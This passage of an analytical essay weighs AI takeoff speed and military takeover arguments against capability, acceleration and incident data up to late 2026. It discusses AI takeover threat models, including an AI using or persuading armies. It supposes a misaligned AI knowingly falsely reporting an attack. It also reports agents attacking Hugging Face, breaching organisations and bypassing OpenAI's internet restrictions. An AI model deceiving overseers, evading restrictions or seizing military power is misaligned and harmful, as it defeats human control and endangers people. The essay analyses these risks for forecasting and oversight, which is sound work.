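Scharre said automation might be slow because many American officers want to keep humans involved, knowing that AI makes mistakes, and because armies often can't tell which new methods work until they fight a war. He also described the pressure to automate faster. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, once asked how the United States should respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" whose decisions were worse but faster. Stock markets have faced a similar problem. Trading programs that react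 within milliseconds have caused sudden crashes, so exchanges introduced automatic halts, but Scharre pointed out that a war has no referee who can call one.

He was especially cautious about nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the chances were about even. An automatic system might have just followed its programming. The interviewer suggested that modern language models could weigh the context better, and perhaps they could, but a misaligned AI in Petrov's position could also report an attack it knew was false.

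Scharre's timeline of decades and AI 2027's timeline of a single year rest on different assumptions. Scharre was describing how human institutions adopt weapons, while in AI 2027 a superintelligence designs the weapons, directs the factories and advises the generals. If a takeoff comes within those decades, armies will at first still consist mostly of human soldiers, remote-controlled drones and some automatic air defences. The AI would have to persuade the generals to build an army like the one in AI 2027 before it could use one.

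## How the speed assumption compares with AI progress up to late 2026

In 2008 nobody could measure how fast AI was approaching human ability, or how far one developer was ahead of the next. By November 2026 several organisations were trying to measure both. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had also broken into other people's networks often enough to provide some evidence about how quickly humans react. Nobody collected these figures to test the old arguments about armies, so the comparison below is original. Its main limit is that none of the systems was a superintelligence.

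### How fast AI has improved

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. A leading model of June 2024 scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year.

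At 14 points a year, AI gains slightly more than one point a month, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical score of about three points either way. By this measure, a government that took 30 days to respond would face an AI that had hardly changed.

A straight line on the index is still compatible with exponential growth in what AI can do. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons have grown exponentially, so Epoch AI takes their logarithm before looking for a change in the trend. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

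Hanson understood Yudkowsky to mean that an AI might double in ability every hour, which is about two thousand times as fast as one doubling every 89 days. At the slower rate, the millionfold improvement at the top of Yudkowsky's range would take almost five years. The comparison is rough because a model that can manage tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as able.

The time horizon is also hardest to measure for the strongest models. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level by spring 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The measurements would therefore be least reliable when people most needed them to detect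 the start of a takeoff.

Recent scores on the index may show some acceleration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. But Epoch has changed how it calculates the scores, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Epoch's page on the trend gives GPT-4 a score of 126, while the website Globaia, which uses later Epoch data, gives 122. Subtracting an old score from a new one could therefore exaggerate recent progress.

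### Is AI speeding up AI?

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a hard takeoff was that AI would improve AI. In a public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the pace had already doubled. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and he called on AI companies to slow down.

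After studying Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewing its staff, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate of that share as about 80 percent.

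These are the best figures available, but outsiders can't check them properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do.

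The acceleration also came mainly from AI helping human researchers. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion only once an AI could completely take over its own improvement.

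The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are similarly mixed. Agents completed 23 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate had at least doubled in seven months. But they succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring a training run and only 25 percent of the time at writing some of the code that runs finished models.

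Commentators disagree about whether this is faster or slower than AI 2027, the story in which AI goes from automated programming to superintelligence in nine months. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a twofold speed-up puts the world several months ahead of the story. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that reality is falling behind it, because the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the story predicted. Both could be right about what they measured, since thezvi relies on benchmark scores at Anthropic and Naam on everyday work at OpenAI.

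Up to late 2026, AI had improved over months and years. Someone who in 2008 expected a takeoff lasting hours or weeks could reply that the takeoff had not started yet.

### Smooth progress before a jump

That reply deserves to be taken seriously, because smooth progress up to 2026 doesn't rule out a threshold like the one in Fermi's reactor.

In a simple model, AI does a share f of all research instantly and humans do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast as before.

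| Share that AI does instantly | Speed of research | Time needed for a year's worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 months |
| 80% | 5 times | 73 days |
| 90% | 10 times | 37 days |
| 99% | 100 times | less than 4 days |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | about 9 hours |

If the automated share grew by ten percentage points a year from 50 percent, research would take four years to go from twice to ten times its speed before automation. In the fifth year the speed would rise without limit. Anyone who extended the trend from the first few years would badly underestimate the speed in the fifth.

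AI doesn't work instantly, and even fully automated research has to wait for experiments and new chips. If that waiting accounted for 5 percent of research time before automation, research could never go more than 20 times as fast. At that limit, a year's progress would still take only 18 days, less than the 30 that the army in the earlier example needs. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and changed its view several times during the study.

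Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Those figures don't fit directly into the formula, because humans still spend time supervising the work, but they show how quickly the automated share could change. A commentator quoted by thezvi extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and found that AI might be close to doing all of the company's research by the end of 2027.

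Given this kind of uncertainty, Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect sudden breaks, because annual assessments would be too slow if AI advanced quickly. They also suggest that governments decide beforehand what would make them change their plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. For an army, that means deciding while progress is still slow who may give which orders, since planning that started only when the jump began would probably come too late.

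A late jump would also give armed forces more years to automate first, which could make them more useful to an AI.

### How long a lead lasts

The second premise of the argument for ignoring armies was that one project would pull far ahead of everyone else. By a count from Epoch's list of models and release dates, the company with the highest score changed nine times between GPT-4's release and June 2026.

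| Developer in the lead | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | March 2025 | April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | December 2025 | 23 |
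| OpenAI | December 2025 | June 2026 | 180 |

Anthropic then took the lead again. Globaia, using later data, counts 12 changes of lead by November. GPT-4 had the longest run in the lead, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also noted in July.

Many of these leads were tiny. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI's best model in June 2026 by 0.8 points, well within the index's margin of error and equal to about three weeks of progress. The largest jump came in September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models put the company 6.6 points ahead of the previous record. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher than those first models, although OpenAI had improved its models by then.

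DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers could run it. Such open models have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, reached a level that a closed model had first passed 133 days earlier. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the delay was 229 days.

No company has yet come close to leaving the others behind, which supports Hanson's view more than Yudkowsky's. If one company's AI had tried to seize power in 2026, an army might have had the help of another AI that was only weeks or months behind, though it's unclear whether the army could have trusted it.

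The lead looks more stable if we compare countries. Every company in the table is American. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, against about 10 percent to China. The open models above are Chinese, so their delays also roughly indicate how far China is behind. Those delays of four to eight months are near the short end of the Cold War gaps Bostrom collected, which ran from one to 60 months. At the present rate of progress, a lead of that length is too short to make a rival's nuclear missiles useless, but it could be long enough if AI made weapons research many times faster.

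The count includes only released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR found the acceleration in unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. A company could therefore be further ahead than its public models suggest.

Soldiers can't do much about an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded, even if they can surround the data centre where a company trains its best AI. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which an open model, GLM 5.3, produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each.

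### How long people took to notice

The clearest evidence of how people react comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's *Featured Research* lists its independent investigation under 26 August.

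OpenAI therefore identified the attackers nine days after they started and a week after they finished. This is close to the ten days the invented example allowed for being sure of a threat. In nine days, AI would improve by about 7 percent if its doubling time were 89 days, but would double 216 times if its doubling time were one hour.

Other incidents became public much sooner or much later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July). But when an agent got around OpenAI's restrictions on 20 September, the incident was public by 25 September.

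These cases probably make detection look easier than it would be in a takeover. The companies had records of what their own agents had done, which a foreign government would not have. We also know only about the agents that somebody caught, so these cases may leave out any AI that was much better at hiding.

People can also be slow to notice a rise in ability when no attack occurs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, 113 days later. METR also judged that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown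 calls, research group says*.

In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. But thezvi writes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration.

In the two-year takeoff that Yudkowsky defended, a 113-day delay would leave about 20 months for a response, so the project would need much better secrecy than Anthropic had. However, Anthropic invited METR in, which a company or an AI that wanted to hide its progress would not do.

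Once companies knew about a problem, they could stop some of their work quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training after the July attack. The company also held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, 39 days after it traced the attack. In late September it again paused training of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

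Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates the release of the company's next flagship to 17 November, less than eight weeks later. At 14 points a year, AI gains about two points in that time. A pause of this length gives people time to investigate and repair a system, but it has little effect on how far AI advances in a year.

Nobody needed soldiers for any of this, because the developers still controlled the computers and were willing to turn things off. If a developer had refused, a government that took 30 days to send soldiers could probably still have acted before the developer's AI became much stronger, given the pace of progress in 2026.

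The same record suggests that existing weapons could be useful to an AI fairly early. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI put both of its new models at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, while Astra was its first public model to reach even "high" for self-improvement. If AI's hacking ability stays ahead of its ability to do research alone, it may be able to break into an army's machines years before it can invent replacements for them.
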